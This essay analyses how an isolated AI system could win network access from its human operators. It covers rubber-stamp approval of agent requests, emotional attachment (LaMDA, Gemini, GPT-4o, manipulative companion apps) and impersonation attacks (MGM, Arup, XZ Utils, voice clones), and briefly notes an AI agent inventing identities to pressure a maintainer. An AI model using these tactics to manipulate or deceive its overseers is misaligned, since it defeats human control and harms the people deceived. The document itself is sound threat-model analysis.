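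Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve nearly all of its requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the share at 93%, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) put it at 97%. These figures don't prove that users are careless, because if 97% of the requests were harmless, a perfectly careful user would approve 97% of them.

To test whether people were reading the requests, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced the text of one request per session with an obviously dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

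Repetition explains only part of the failure, since more than four in five testers missed the command even near the start. They were working in a test environment, so they had less to lose than developers working on their own projects. Anthropic also had a reason to highlight human error, because it published the result to support replacing manual approval with an automated check. Even so, the setting probably does not fully explain such a low detection rate.

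Developers' own accounts fit the experiment. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 people who use coding agents about how often they approved seven types of action without close review. The highest figure was for access to the internet, external services or connected tools, which 36% approved this way often or very often. The lowest was for reading passwords and other sensitive files, at 21%. Approving network access this way may be sensible on an ordinary networked computer, because agents often need to look things up, but it means that many developers are in the habit of approving the one kind of request an isolated system would need them to grant.

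Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, nearly as many as the 67% of other developers who did. Reviewing the code doesn't show everything the agent did while writing it, because a command can send data elsewhere and leave no trace in the finished program.

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. Just under half said they read requests carefully, a third said they skimmed them and a fifth said they approved by default. Respondents probably overstated how careful they were. The survey also found that 82% were more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment, which is more worrying for anyone relying on an air gap. This is reasonable when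 the isolation is secure and the request stays inside it, but an operator who sees the air gap as the real protection may be less careful about requests that could breach it.

People without a software background can be much stricter about some of an AI assistant's excessive requests than about others. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 such people supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to approve every action allowed 40% of the excessive ones. In this group, 30 of 34 let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, but only 7 let it announce publicly that the user was travelling.

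These participants refused far more often than Anthropic's testers. This may be because they saw only 18 requests, each described in plain language, but the tasks and the people also differed. They most readily approved the action that looked most innocent.

Some people also act despite doubts when they use chatbots. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes an experiment in which 77 people answered quizzes, summarised articles and planned trips with a language model that the researchers had seeded with plausible falsehoods. Those who relied most on the model copied whole paragraphs and often skipped understanding the task first. Some hesitated over a false statement and then accepted it.

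### How approval becomes a habit

Each time a user approves a harmless request, the work continues, while refusing it or stopping to read it takes time. After hundreds of harmless requests, the user has learned that reading makes no difference. If one request in a thousand is dangerous and each takes ten seconds to read properly, the user would have to read for nearly three hours for each dangerous request caught. One of Salerno's interviewees complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the purpose of using an agent to save time. A third of those surveyed said they had become less careful over time.

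Reading a request often doesn't tell the user much either. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most approval requests in commercial products show a raw command on a single line. That command may only start a script whose contents the user cannot see. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents causing problems with users' files. Failures of user review contributed to 105 of them, mostly because users had switched on automatic approval, but in 31 cases because the request did not make clear what the command would do.

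A habit of approving requests can turn into a permanent setting. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) reports that 13 of 16 AI agent users chose "Always Allow" simply to make permission requests go away, and only three read the requests carefully. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point bypassed permission requests altogether or told the program to stop asking about commands. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks turned off. Once the checks are off, the agent does not ask, so even an attentive user has no request to review.

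An operator of an isolated system would probably see fewer requests than a developer does, and most would concern the machine itself, but the same learning could happen over months. If the system asks for files, software updates and changes to settings, and its requests are always justified, the operator learns to approve the next one, whether or not the system intends this.

### What restores attention

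People look more closely at requests that seem out of place. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 77% said they checked requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully, and 64% said the same of unexpected requests. This protects against an agent that makes mistakes, but it would protect less against a system that waited until its request fitted the task.

Users also scrutinise some kinds of decision more than others. Claude Code sometimes presents a plan for approval before it starts work, and Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of these plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. A plan is easier to judge because it describes what the agent is trying to do. The comparison exaggerates how much safer it is to review plans, however, since people may reject a plan because they prefer a different approach.

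People seem less likely to approve risky requests when they have something concrete to inspect. Wu and colleagues found that developers who looked at diffs, line-by-line displays of changes to a file, were less likely to approve four of the seven types of action, including destructive commands and access to sensitive files. Internet access was not among the four. This is a correlation, and careful people may both read diffs and refuse more requests. But *Trusting the Tool* reports a similar pattern in research on AI advice: explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone, and can increase it otherwise. A fluent justification for a network connection could therefore make an operator more confident without making the claim any easier to check.

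General warnings have a poor record. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* cites a randomised trial from 2026 whose title states that warnings that "ChatGPT can make mistakes" fail. In Wu's survey, 70% of developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how much people used agents, a possible confounder because heavy users may hear about more incidents and approve more requests. Developers of safety-critical systems were also less careful than others about six of the seven types of action.

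One obvious remedy for fatigue is to make fewer requests, and Yan tested a version of this. Some participants first set rules to always allow, always refuse or ask about each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting things. This cut the average number of requests from 18 to about 11. Yet these participants approved 67% of the excessive actions they were asked about, compared with 40% among those who were asked about every action. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which put off most of the decisions the rules were meant to settle. The two percentages are not strictly comparable, because the rules determined which actions people saw, but the group with rules also blocked fewer excessive actions overall.

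A more promising approach is to have people commit to a judgement before they see the machine's. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that this reduces over-reliance on AI recommendations. With an isolated system, the operator would decide what access a task requires before the system asks for any, and could then compare each request with that decision instead of judging it mid-task. This only helps if the operator can work out what the task requires without asking the system.

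## Emotional attachment and vulnerability

An operator who has grown attached to a system might read a request, know that the rules forbid it and approve it anyway, as Steve does when he turns on the camera for his simulated wife. This differs from approval out of habit, where the operator may never have read the request.

People became attached to conversational programs almost as soon as they existed. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, published a program called ELIZA. Its best-known version imitated a psychotherapist, largely by turning users' statements into questions. Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him work on it for months and knew that it was only a program. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he recalls that she asked him to leave the room after a few exchanges with ELIZA.

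### How attachment forms

A chatbot replies attentively at any hour, for as long as a user wants to talk. It can refer back to what the user said earlier and respond in ways that seem understanding, which is much of what people value in a good listener. On a night shift, it may also be the only thing in the building that an operator can talk to.

People tend to disclose more when they feel listened to, and to feel closer to the listener after disclosing something private. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, had 981 people talk to ChatGPT every day for four weeks. In the typed conversations, the chatbot's messages contained about as much self-disclosure as the participants' own, which may mean each side was mirroring the other. An operator's disclosures over months of small talk could also give a system a good deal of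 information about them.

People also treat chatbots as if someone were there. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, found that users said goodbye in 23% of 2,650 conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, although they could have just closed the window. The linguist Emily Bender told Tiku (2022), in *The Google engineer who thinks the company's AI has come to life*, that machines can now generate words mindlessly, but "we haven't learned how to stop imagining a mind behind them". This habit may strengthen attachment. In the study by Fang and colleagues, people who thought the chatbot shared their emotions ended up more dependent on it, though the dependence could equally have caused the belief.

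### Grief, loneliness and exhaustion

A bereaved person may badly want to believe that the person they lost has returned, and testing that belief means risking a second loss. Tegmark's story depends on this, but a simulation of a dead person can also move someone who isn't deceived by it. In 2021 the *San Francisco Chronicle* reported that Joshua Barbeau had used a service called Project December to create a chatbot modelled on his fiancée, eight years after her death. He found the conversations moving, though he didn't believe she had returned.

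There is still little research on simulations of the dead. Xygkou and colleagues (2023) interviewed ten mourners who had used chatbots, some to simulate the person they had lost and others as a listener or friend. Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska (2024) describe hypothetical ways companies could abuse these simulations, such as having a simulated grandmother advertise products to her grandchild. The interviews are weak evidence about whether a simulation could deceive someone who had not asked for it, because the mourners who used simulations had chosen them and understood what they were.

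Fraudsters look for loneliness, which is better evidence that it makes people easier to exploit. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, interviewed 145 people who had worked in romance-fraud operations, many of them victims of human trafficking. The fraudsters build a relationship with a target over weeks of messages, then persuade them to make fake investments. They favour people who are lonely, eager for company and able to pay, and they drop those who remain doubtful. Since a bad choice of target wastes weeks of work, they have good reason to choose well.

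Exhaustion can make people give in to a request even without an emotional bond. Frenda and colleagues (2016), in *Sleep deprivation and false confessions*, asked volunteers to sign a statement falsely admitting that they had pressed a forbidden key during a computer task. Half of those who had stayed awake all night signed at the first request, compared with 18% of those who had slept. The same weakness may have helped the strangers who pressured a tired software maintainer into sharing control of a project.

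### Blake Lemoine and LaMDA

The closest case to an attached operator is that of Blake Lemoine, a software engineer who had worked at Google for seven years. In autumn 2021 he began talking to LaMDA, Google's system for building chatbots, as part of his job. He had signed up to test whether it produced discriminatory language or hate speech. When the conversations turned to religion, he noticed the chatbot producing statements about its rights and personhood, and he pursued the subject. He came to believe that LaMDA was a person. He told Nitasha Tiku of The Washington Post that he had reached this conclusion as a priest and had then tried to prove it with experiments.

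In April 2022 Lemoine sent senior executives a document arguing that LaMDA might be sentient, meaning capable of feelings and experiences. Google vice president Blaise Agüera y Arcas and the company's head of responsible innovation investigated his claims and rejected them. Lemoine also invited a lawyer to represent LaMDA and spoke to a representative of the House Judiciary Committee about what he considered unethical conduct at Google. In June the company placed him on paid leave for breaking its confidentiality policy, and he took his claims to the press. Just before he lost access to his account, he asked a mailing list of 200 colleagues to take good care of LaMDA while he was away, but nobody replied.

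Google said there was no evidence that LaMDA was sentient and a lot of evidence against it. According to Michigan Public's *The Google engineer who sees company's AI as 'sentient'* (2022), the company added that hundreds of its researchers and engineers had talked to the system and nobody else had claimed that it seemed alive. However, a colleague helped Lemoine conduct the interview with LaMDA that he published. Google dismissed Lemoine in July. In a statement reproduced by TechTarget, it called his claims "wholly unfounded" and accused him of persistently violating its data security policies. He still believed that some AI systems were sentient when Futurism interviewed him in 2023.

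Lemoine denied that hiring a lawyer had been his idea. *Google's suspended AI engineer corrects the record* (Lodewick, 2022) reports his claim that LaMDA asked him to find one and chose to retain the lawyer after a conversation at Lemoine's house. This is only Lemoine's account, and even if LaMDA produced such a request, it did so after he had spent months discussing its rights with it.

The published conversations suggest that Lemoine's expectations shaped LaMDA's replies. In an exchange quoted by Vice, he told LaMDA he assumed it wanted more people at Google to know it was sentient, and it agreed. But when Tiku asked LaMDA whether it ever thought of itself as a person, it said no. Lemoine explained that she had never treated it like a person, so it had told her what it thought she wanted to hear. That explanation undermines his own evidence, because a system that tells questioners what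 they want to hear would have done the same with him. Lemoine also acknowledges in *Is LaMDA Sentient?* (2022) that he joined several sessions into one interview and edited some of the questions, so readers cannot tell exactly how he led up to each reply.

There is no evidence that LaMDA was trying to gain an advocate, or that it pursued any aim from one conversation to the next. Yet Lemoine broke his employer's rules for its benefit. An operator who became attached to a system could likewise break the rules to give it network access. The isolation would then fail even if the first of the five conditions, that the system acts to gain access, were not met.

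The comparison has limits, because Lemoine did not give LaMDA any new technical access. He also raised the matter with his managers before going public, whereas Steve kept his simulated wife secret. An organisation has a much better chance of stopping an employee who argues openly for a system than one who quietly helps it.

### The Gavalas lawsuit

In March 2026 the father of Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old man from Florida, sued Google over his son's death. No court had ruled on the lawsuit's allegations by April. *Google Gemini was a deadly 'AI wife' for this 36-year-old* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that, according to the lawsuit, Gavalas talked to a voice version of Google's Gemini chatbot as if it were his wife. He allegedly came to believe that it was conscious and trapped in a warehouse near Miami's airport. The lawsuit says that in September 2025 he travelled to the area, armed, to intercept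 a truck that never appeared, and that he died a few days later.

According to ABA Journal's *Google's AI platform incited man's death by suicide and 'mass casualty' attempt*, the complaint alleges that Gemini convinced the man it was a sentient superintelligence and that he had been chosen to free it. It also allegedly told him that his father was working for a foreign intelligence service. If it did, it would have turned him against someone well placed to question the story. CBS News reports that the complaint accuses Google of deliberately designing Gemini to stay in character and to keep users engaged through emotional dependency.

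Google replied that it had designed Gemini not to encourage violence or self-harm, and that the chatbot had made clear to Gavalas that it was an AI and repeatedly referred him to a crisis hotline. It conceded that its models are not perfect. AI Law Wiki's *Gavalas v Google LLC* (2026) notes that the company had not filed a formal answer by April.

The family's lawyer said that Gavalas had been going through a divorce and had first turned to Gemini for comfort and to talk about things like video games. He was a customer in severe distress with no authority over Gemini's connections, and Gemini was not captive, so his case cannot show how a healthy employee would behave. But if both the complaint and Google's reply are accurate, he set out to free a chatbot that had told him it was an AI. Reminding an operator that a system is only software might therefore do little to weaken a belief that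 it is suffering.

### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

Many ordinary users have also become attached to particular models. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model with a warm and agreeable style, with GPT-5. Many users protested, and within days the company promised to bring GPT-4o back. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a user who credited it with helping them through anxiety and depression. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, remarked on how attached some people were to specific models.

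OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT again in February 2026. By then only 0.1% of users chose it on a given day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026), though given ChatGPT's popularity that could still mean hundreds of thousands of people. *OpenAI Just Killed the ChatGPT Model* (Small, 2026) reports that more than 21,000 people signed a petition to save it. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes users who made their own replacements before the model disappeared.

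Attachment was only part of the reason for the protests. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analysed 1,482 social media posts from the campaign to keep GPT-4o. About 27% expressed a personal bond with the model, such as companionship, and 13% expressed practical dependence, for example because the user had built it into their work. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) studied posts about the first replacement and found language of attachment in 78% of the Japanese posts and 38% of the English ones. People who post about losing a model are probably more attached to it than most users, so these figures do not measure how common attachment is among all users. OpenAI (2026) said it restored the model partly because some paying users needed more time to move tasks such as creative work to its successor.

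A researcher quoted in *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) considers this kind of attachment a safety concern, because a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. Nothing suggests that GPT-4o tried to cause the protests. Still, the company reversed a decision about the model under pressure from users whose only leverage was their subscriptions. An operator who became attached to an AI system could grant it network access directly, without having to petition a company.

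### Measuring emotional reliance

Most people who use a general-purpose chatbot do not become emotionally reliant on it. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, a joint OpenAI and MIT study, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) used automated classifiers to look for signs of emotion in over 3 million conversations and collected 4,076 survey responses. Most users talked to ChatGPT in fairly neutral or task-oriented ways, and a small group produced a disproportionate share of the emotional conversations. Even among the heaviest users of its voice mode, only a minority thought of ChatGPT as a friend.

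In the four-week trial from the same project, Fang and colleagues randomly assigned participants to text or one of two voices, and to personal, non-personal or freely chosen topics. Participants had to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day, and on average used it only slightly longer. Those who used it longer each day were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it at the end of the month, and they socialised less with other people. These differences remained after the researchers adjusted for participants' starting scores.

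This does not prove that heavy use causes dependence. The researchers assigned the type of conversation but let participants decide how long to talk, so people who were already becoming dependent may have chosen to talk for longer. The trial also had no group without a chatbot. *Chatbot Companionship* (2024), a survey of companion-app users, also leaves cause and effect unclear. It found no direct link between session length and loneliness, but people who used the apps more had smaller social networks. The apps may have displaced their friends, or people with few friends may have turned to the apps.

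One of Tegmark's suggested precautions was to disable every form of communication with Prometheus except typing. This would rule out a simulated face and voice, but it might not prevent attachment. In the trial, participants who typed became more dependent than those who spoke for the same amount of daily use, and their conversations were more emotional. In everyday use, however, Phang and colleagues found that most signs of emotion were 3 to 10 times as common in voice conversations as in text. But everyday users choose between text and voice, and those who want a personal conversation may prefer to speak, so the randomised trial is probably the better guide to the effect of typing itself.

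### Chatbots that discourage goodbyes

Some companion apps manipulate users to keep them from leaving. De Freitas and colleagues tested six apps by having a language model play the user, exchange a few messages and say goodbye. Five of the apps responded manipulatively to 37% of the farewells, for example by making the user feel guilty or by ignoring the goodbye. The rate ranged from 13.5% to 59% across the five. The sixth app, which focused on wellness and was run by a public benefit corporation, never did this. The difference suggests that the behaviour depends on how a company designs its product and is not inevitable with a language model.

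The researchers tested whether these replies work on people by having 1,161 American adults chat with a bot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Participants sent an average of 0.23 further messages after a neutral reply and 3.6 after one that hinted at something still to be told. The other four manipulative replies also kept people talking longer. Curiosity and anger helped explain the effect, but enjoyment and guilt did not.

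The researchers then read 250 conversations in which people kept talking after a manipulative reply. Three-quarters of these people repeated that they were leaving, and more than two-fifths answered politely, some of them reassuring the bot. They had been talking to it for only 15 minutes, so attachment can hardly explain their politeness. Ordinary manners can keep people talking to a system after they have decided to leave.

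However, even the most effective reply kept people for an average of only 98 seconds, compared with 16 seconds after the neutral one. In a further experiment, manipulative replies made people more inclined to stop using the app, and needy or coercive ones had the strongest effect. A system that openly pressured its operators to keep talking might lose their goodwill.

### Trust in a simulated romance fraud

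Gressel and colleagues tested whether a language model could build trust over a week and then exploit that trust. They told 22 volunteers that they would get to know two people by text message. One was a person trained for the study, and the other was a language model. The volunteers spent at least 15 minutes a day texting each one. On the seventh day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app.

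The volunteers trusted the model more than the human, and the difference was largest in emotional trust. They sent it most of their messages, and several described it as a good listener. When the model asked them to install the app, 46% did, compared with 18% when the human asked. A few had briefly suspected that the model was an AI but accepted its explanations. Once the researchers revealed that one partner had been a machine, 20 of the 22 volunteers correctly identified which.

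The sample was so small that a few people changing their minds would have altered the percentages considerably. It also came mostly from a university community and excluded ten people who had dropped out. The human partners had only six hours of training, whereas real fraudsters have months of practice. The human partners asked for a puzzle game and the model asked for a productivity tool, so some volunteers may have found one app more useful. The result is good evidence that a model can match an amateur, but not that it would beat a professional.

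Installing an unfamiliar program because a friendly correspondent suggested it is fairly close to what an operator would have to do. The important difference is that the volunteers thought they were talking to a person, while an operator normally knows that the system is an AI. The experiment is therefore more relevant to a system that poses as a colleague. This kind of manipulation would also be difficult to catch by scanning messages. When the researchers ran three commercial content filters on 250 simulated romance-fraud conversations, the filters detected none, because friendly conversation contains nothing that such filters are designed to detect.

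### Whether staff would be different

Most of this evidence comes from people who wanted company or had agreed to make conversation, whereas operators have a job to do and rules to follow. Google's experience suggests that the job and the rules protect most operators. Google says hundreds of its employees talked to LaMDA and only one became its advocate. Margaret Mitchell, a former leader of Google's AI ethics team, read a shortened version of Lemoine's document and saw a computer program. Agüera y Arcas rejected Lemoine's claims even though he had written that he increasingly felt he was talking to something intelligent, so people can have that feeling without acting on it.

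Technical knowledge is not a reliable defence. Lemoine had studied computer science and worked on AI at Google, and Mitchell used to introduce him to new colleagues as the company's conscience. His concern for others may have made him receptive. An employer would not want to screen out that quality, especially from an AI safety team.

Keeping the conversation to work might not prevent attachment either. Among the heavier users in Fang's trial, those given non-personal topics became more dependent than those who talked about whatever they liked. The researchers compare these topics to using a general assistant, which is much closer to an operator's work than using a companion app. Some people who protested about GPT-4o also wrote as if they had lost a trusted colleague. Someone who relies on a system for daily work could therefore become attached to it without ever wanting a companion.

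If any employee can connect the system alone, there is a risk even if only one in several hundred would act as Lemoine did. Who is vulnerable also changes over time. An operator who has worked with a system for years without any interest in its feelings may become vulnerable after losing a partner or going through a divorce, and screening new staff would not catch this.

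## Impersonation and false identities

An AI system could pose as a colleague the operator already trusts, so it would not have to earn that trust itself. This might work even on an operator who feels no attachment to the system. Human attackers have broken into large companies this way, in one case after a single phone call to a help desk.

### Why a claimed identity works

Gatekeepers rarely judge a request on its merits alone. A help-desk worker who gets a call about a locked account has no reason to doubt that the caller needs a new password, and only has to decide whether the caller is who they claim to be. If the worker misjudges this, the rest of the request looks routine.

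The psychologist Robert Cialdini's book *Influence* (1984) describes several reasons people comply with requests, four of which recur in impersonation frauds. People tend to defer to authority and more readily help someone familiar or likeable. They want something more when it is about to run out, and a fraudster's deadline uses similar pressure to leave no time for checking. When unsure what to do, they also look at what others are doing, which Cialdini calls social proof. An attacker can exploit this by inventing several people who all appear to agree.

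These tendencies usually serve people well, since nearly everyone who claims to be a colleague is one. A help desk that turned away every caller it could not identify with certainty would leave many employees unable to work.

### The MGM help desk

MGM Resorts, which runs casinos and hotels, lost the use of many of its computer systems in September 2023. According to Card Player's *New Report Offers Insight On MGM Casino Hackers*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation, a hacker called the company's technical support team, posed as an employee and asked for a password change.

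Kolide's *What Everyone Got Wrong About the MGM Hack* quotes a Bloomberg report in which a former employee said that the support team required only a name, an employee number and a date of birth for a reset. Those details identify the account, but someone other than its owner can know them.

A few minutes after the password reset, the real employee received a notification and reported it to the IT department, but the hackers were already in. MGM had a way to reach him but used it only after changing his password. If the support team had been required to confirm the request with him first, for example by calling the number on file, the attack would probably have failed at that point.

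MGM's chief executive, Bill Hornbuckle, said the company had two internal call centres and hackers deceived the one serving its technical staff, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *‘Corporate terrorism at its finest’* (2023). For four or five days, the company's 36,000 hotel rooms and some regional properties had no working phones, casino systems or room-key systems. MGM did not pay the ransom. Hornbuckle put the cost of the attack at about $100 million.

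The Star's *MGM Resorts hackers broke in after tricking IT service desk* (2023) reports that Okta, which sells login software, had warned in August about similar attacks on its customers. Such a warning helps only if it reaches the people who answer the phone and changes what they are allowed to do.

### Marks and Spencer and the Co-op

Archie Norman, chairman of the British retailer Marks and Spencer, told MPs that attackers had got into the company's systems on 17 April 2025 through "sophisticated impersonation" (Business and Trade Sub-Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2025). They posed as a specific person and had that person's details. The company noticed them two days later.

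Norman said that the attackers got in partly through a third party, but did not say whose staff they had deceived or what those staff had checked. Tata Consultancy Services, a long-standing IT contractor for M&S, denied that attackers had compromised any of its systems or users, according to Retail Systems' *TCS denies breach in wake of M&S cyber attack*. The BBC's *Beware phony IT calls after Co-op and M&S hacks* reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre responded to the retail attacks by urging companies to review how their help desks identify staff before resetting passwords. This advice suggests that the weakness was in help desks' identity checks, but does not confirm that this was the case at M&S.

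M&S first estimated that the attack would cut its profit by £300 million before insurance and other recoveries. M&S's *Full Year Results for the 52 Weeks Ended 28 March 2026* list £131.3 million in costs related to the attack and £100 million in insurance proceeds. Adjusted profit, which leaves out those costs but includes the insurance money, fell by 23.8%.

A second retailer, the Co-op, was attacked eight days after M&S and has described the deception more fully. Rob Elsey, its head of technology, told the Business and Trade Sub-Committee that the attackers had posed as a colleague and correctly answered several security questions to get the colleague's account reset.

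About an hour later the attackers began misusing the account. The Co-op's automatic defences detected this within minutes, and the company prevented the attackers from deploying ransomware. The attackers still copied members' names, contact details and dates of birth, and staff had to supply shops manually for about two weeks. The air-gapped payment systems kept working.

Investigators have linked the attacks on MGM and the British retailers to a loose group of hackers known as Scattered Spider. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Ongoing Campaign by SCATTERED SPIDER* reports that in almost all the 2025 incidents it observed, callers correctly answered the help desk's verification questions. The FBI and CISA's *Scattered Spider* (2023, updated 2025), a US advisory, says the group collects personal details from social media, leaked databases and other sources. More questions of the same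 kind would therefore add little protection. Callers would have found it much harder to pass a check on something only the real employee has, or to get confirmation from a manager who knows that employee.

An AI system that reads a team's emails or files could learn many details of its private conversations and internal projects. If an operator receives a message that mentions such details, they are proof that a colleague sent it only if the system had no access to them.

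The hackers kept using false identities after the break-ins. The FBI and CISA advisory describes members of the group joining calls where a company's staff were discussing how to respond to the attack. Card Player's summary reports that the hackers also threatened some employees with violence to get their login details, a form of coercion that could work even on someone who recognised the fraud.

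The retail attacks do not seem to have required rare talent. *UK Arrests Four in 'Scattered Spider' Ransom Group* (Krebs, 2025) reports that British police arrested four people aged 17 to 20 over them. An arrest does not prove guilt, but the suspects' ages fit the view that an attacker needs the right information and a weak procedure more than exceptional persuasiveness. Norman said that 50,000 people worked on M&S's systems and that an attacker had to be lucky with only one of them. An isolated AI system has far fewer people to try.

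### The Arup video call

In January 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, sent fraudsters HK$200 million (about US$25.6 million). The South China Morning Post reports that he worked in finance and had received a message that appeared to come from the company's UK-based chief financial officer, telling him to carry out a secret transaction.

The employee was suspicious at first, according to Fortune (2024), but then joined a video call on which he seemed to see the chief financial officer and other colleagues. *Deepfake video conference sees criminals escape with HK$200 million* (Gangcuangco) quotes a Hong Kong police officer as saying that everyone the employee saw on the call was fake. Construction Management reports that, according to police, the fraudsters made the imitations from past video conferences.

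The call combined a senior executive's authority with familiar faces and apparent agreement among several colleagues. It must have been especially convincing because a video call was once a good way to check a suspicious message. But the fraudsters had arranged this call themselves, so it could only confirm their story.

Construction Management reports that the Arup employee discovered the fraud when he spoke to the company's head office. He could have stopped it by asking them earlier, but the supposed secrecy of the transaction discouraged him. He had several chances to ask, since he made 15 transfers over a week. According to Hong Kong Free Press (2024), all the money had gone by the time police received a report on 29 January. Steve's simulated wife also asks him for secrecy to discourage him from checking.

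A second approver for the transfers would have helped only if that person had contacted the chief financial officer independently, because someone who joined the same call would have seen the same convincing faces.

### The XZ Utils maintainer

The attackers in the XZ Utils case invented people instead of imitating real ones, and spent more than two years on the deception. XZ Utils is a set of data-compression tools included in most versions of the Linux operating system. Its maintainer, Lasse Collin, was unpaid. The software engineer Russ Cox reconstructed the attack from public records in *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024).

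In late 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began contributing useful changes to the project. The following spring, other accounts complained on its mailing list that Collin was too slow, and pressed him to bring in another maintainer. Collin replied that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do, and reminded them that the project was an unpaid hobby. He also mentioned that Jia Tan might take on a larger role. By 2023 Jia Tan was publishing new versions.

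Two versions of XZ Utils published in February and March 2024 contained a hidden backdoor that could have let an attacker run commands on many of the servers that installed them. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, found it while investigating why remote logins were taking about half a second longer than they should. He made it public on 29 March, before the affected versions had reached most stable releases of Linux, so the direct damage was small compared with the losses at MGM or Arup.

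Many people suspect that the complaining accounts and Jia Tan belonged to the same operation, though nobody has publicly established who ran it. The complaints used social proof by making it seem that several users wanted the same thing. They also gave an exhausted maintainer a reason to welcome Jia Tan's help.

Collin could judge the code that Jia Tan sent him, and for a long time it was good. He had no practical way to check who Jia Tan was, and contributors to free software often use pseudonyms for innocent reasons. An independent comparison of the published packages with the project's public source code would have been more useful, because it could have exposed a malicious script that was only in the packages.

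Requiring two maintainers to approve each version would have protected the project less than one might expect, because the attacker had become the second maintainer. Two-person approval protects a project only if neither person chose or trained the other while deceived about the other's identity.

Pressure of this kind does not always succeed. In April 2024 the OpenJS Foundation, which supports JavaScript projects, described a similar approach in a joint alert with the Open Source Security Foundation. Several people had emailed OpenJS asking to become maintainers of a project despite having done little work on it, and OpenJS gave none of them access. The emails went to a council, whose members could compare them and notice how alike they were, whereas Collin dealt with the complaints largely on his own.

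An AI model could keep up several false identities at once with much less effort than a human group needed to keep up the XZ Utils identities for years. The agent in AISI's July 2026 test invented identities to pressure a maintainer.

### Passing as a person

As far as anyone has shown, the attackers at MGM and the Co-op were people who talked to other people without using AI. To do the same in writing, a model would first have to pass as human. Jones and Bergen (2025) tested whether models can do this in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, using a game that the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950. A judge exchanges text messages with a person and a machine at the same time, then decides which is the person.

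In the experiment, 126 undergraduates and 158 people recruited online took turns as the judge and as the human being judged. The researchers analysed 1,023 games of up to five minutes each. They told some of the models to play a shy young person who used slang and knew internet culture. When OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had those instructions, judges picked it over the real person as the human in 73% of its games. With the same instructions, Meta's LLaMa-3.1 was picked in 56% of its games, which was not significantly different from how often judges picked the real person.

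Without a character to play, the two models passed in only 36% and 38% of games. Weizenbaum's ELIZA, which the researchers included to check that judges were paying attention, passed in 23%. The result therefore depended on someone giving the model a suitable identity. Newer, more capable models might devise one themselves, but this experiment did not test that.

Judges who knew more about language models, or used chatbots more often, were not consistently better at spotting the models. In 61% of games, judges made small talk about topics like daily life or work. They did better when they wrote something strange to see how the other side would react, but few people would do that to a colleague.

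The test was in one way harder for the models than an impersonation at work would be, because the judges knew that one of the two was a machine. Gressel's volunteers texted a model for a week without knowing it was a machine, and mostly accepted it as a person. The test was easier in other ways, because a model only had to pass as a human for five minutes with a stranger. To pose as an operator's colleague, it would have to get right a shared history and a writing style that the operator knows well.

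The judges also saw both conversations in identical windows. An operator at a terminal that displays only the system's output knows that the system wrote the messages, even if they appear under a person's name. Confusion is more likely where people and an AI system post in the same chat channel or work queue. Keeping human instructions on a channel that the system cannot write to would make many impersonations impossible, however well the model could imitate a person.

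### Recognising a cloned voice

A familiar voice is more persuasive than a familiar name, and software can now copy a voice from a short recording. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (2025), Barrington, Cooper and Farid found that listeners who heard a real speaker and an AI clone of that speaker judged the two to be the same person about 80% of the time. Listeners recognised an AI-generated voice as artificial only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

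Lavan and colleagues found something similar in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (2025). Listeners judged 58% of cloned voices to be human, compared with 62% of genuine recordings and only 41% of AI voices that did not copy a particular speaker. People who are listening for fakes therefore also reject many real voices. A help desk whose staff judged callers by ear would turn away honest callers and still let some impostors through.

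*Warning: Humans cannot reliably detect speech deepfakes* (Mai et al., 2023) reports an earlier experiment in which 529 people tried to pick out artificial speech in English or Mandarin and succeeded 73% of the time. Hearing examples of fake speech beforehand improved their results only slightly. The experiments used different recordings and software, so the lower figures from 2025 do not by themselves prove that detection has become harder, although voice cloning has improved.

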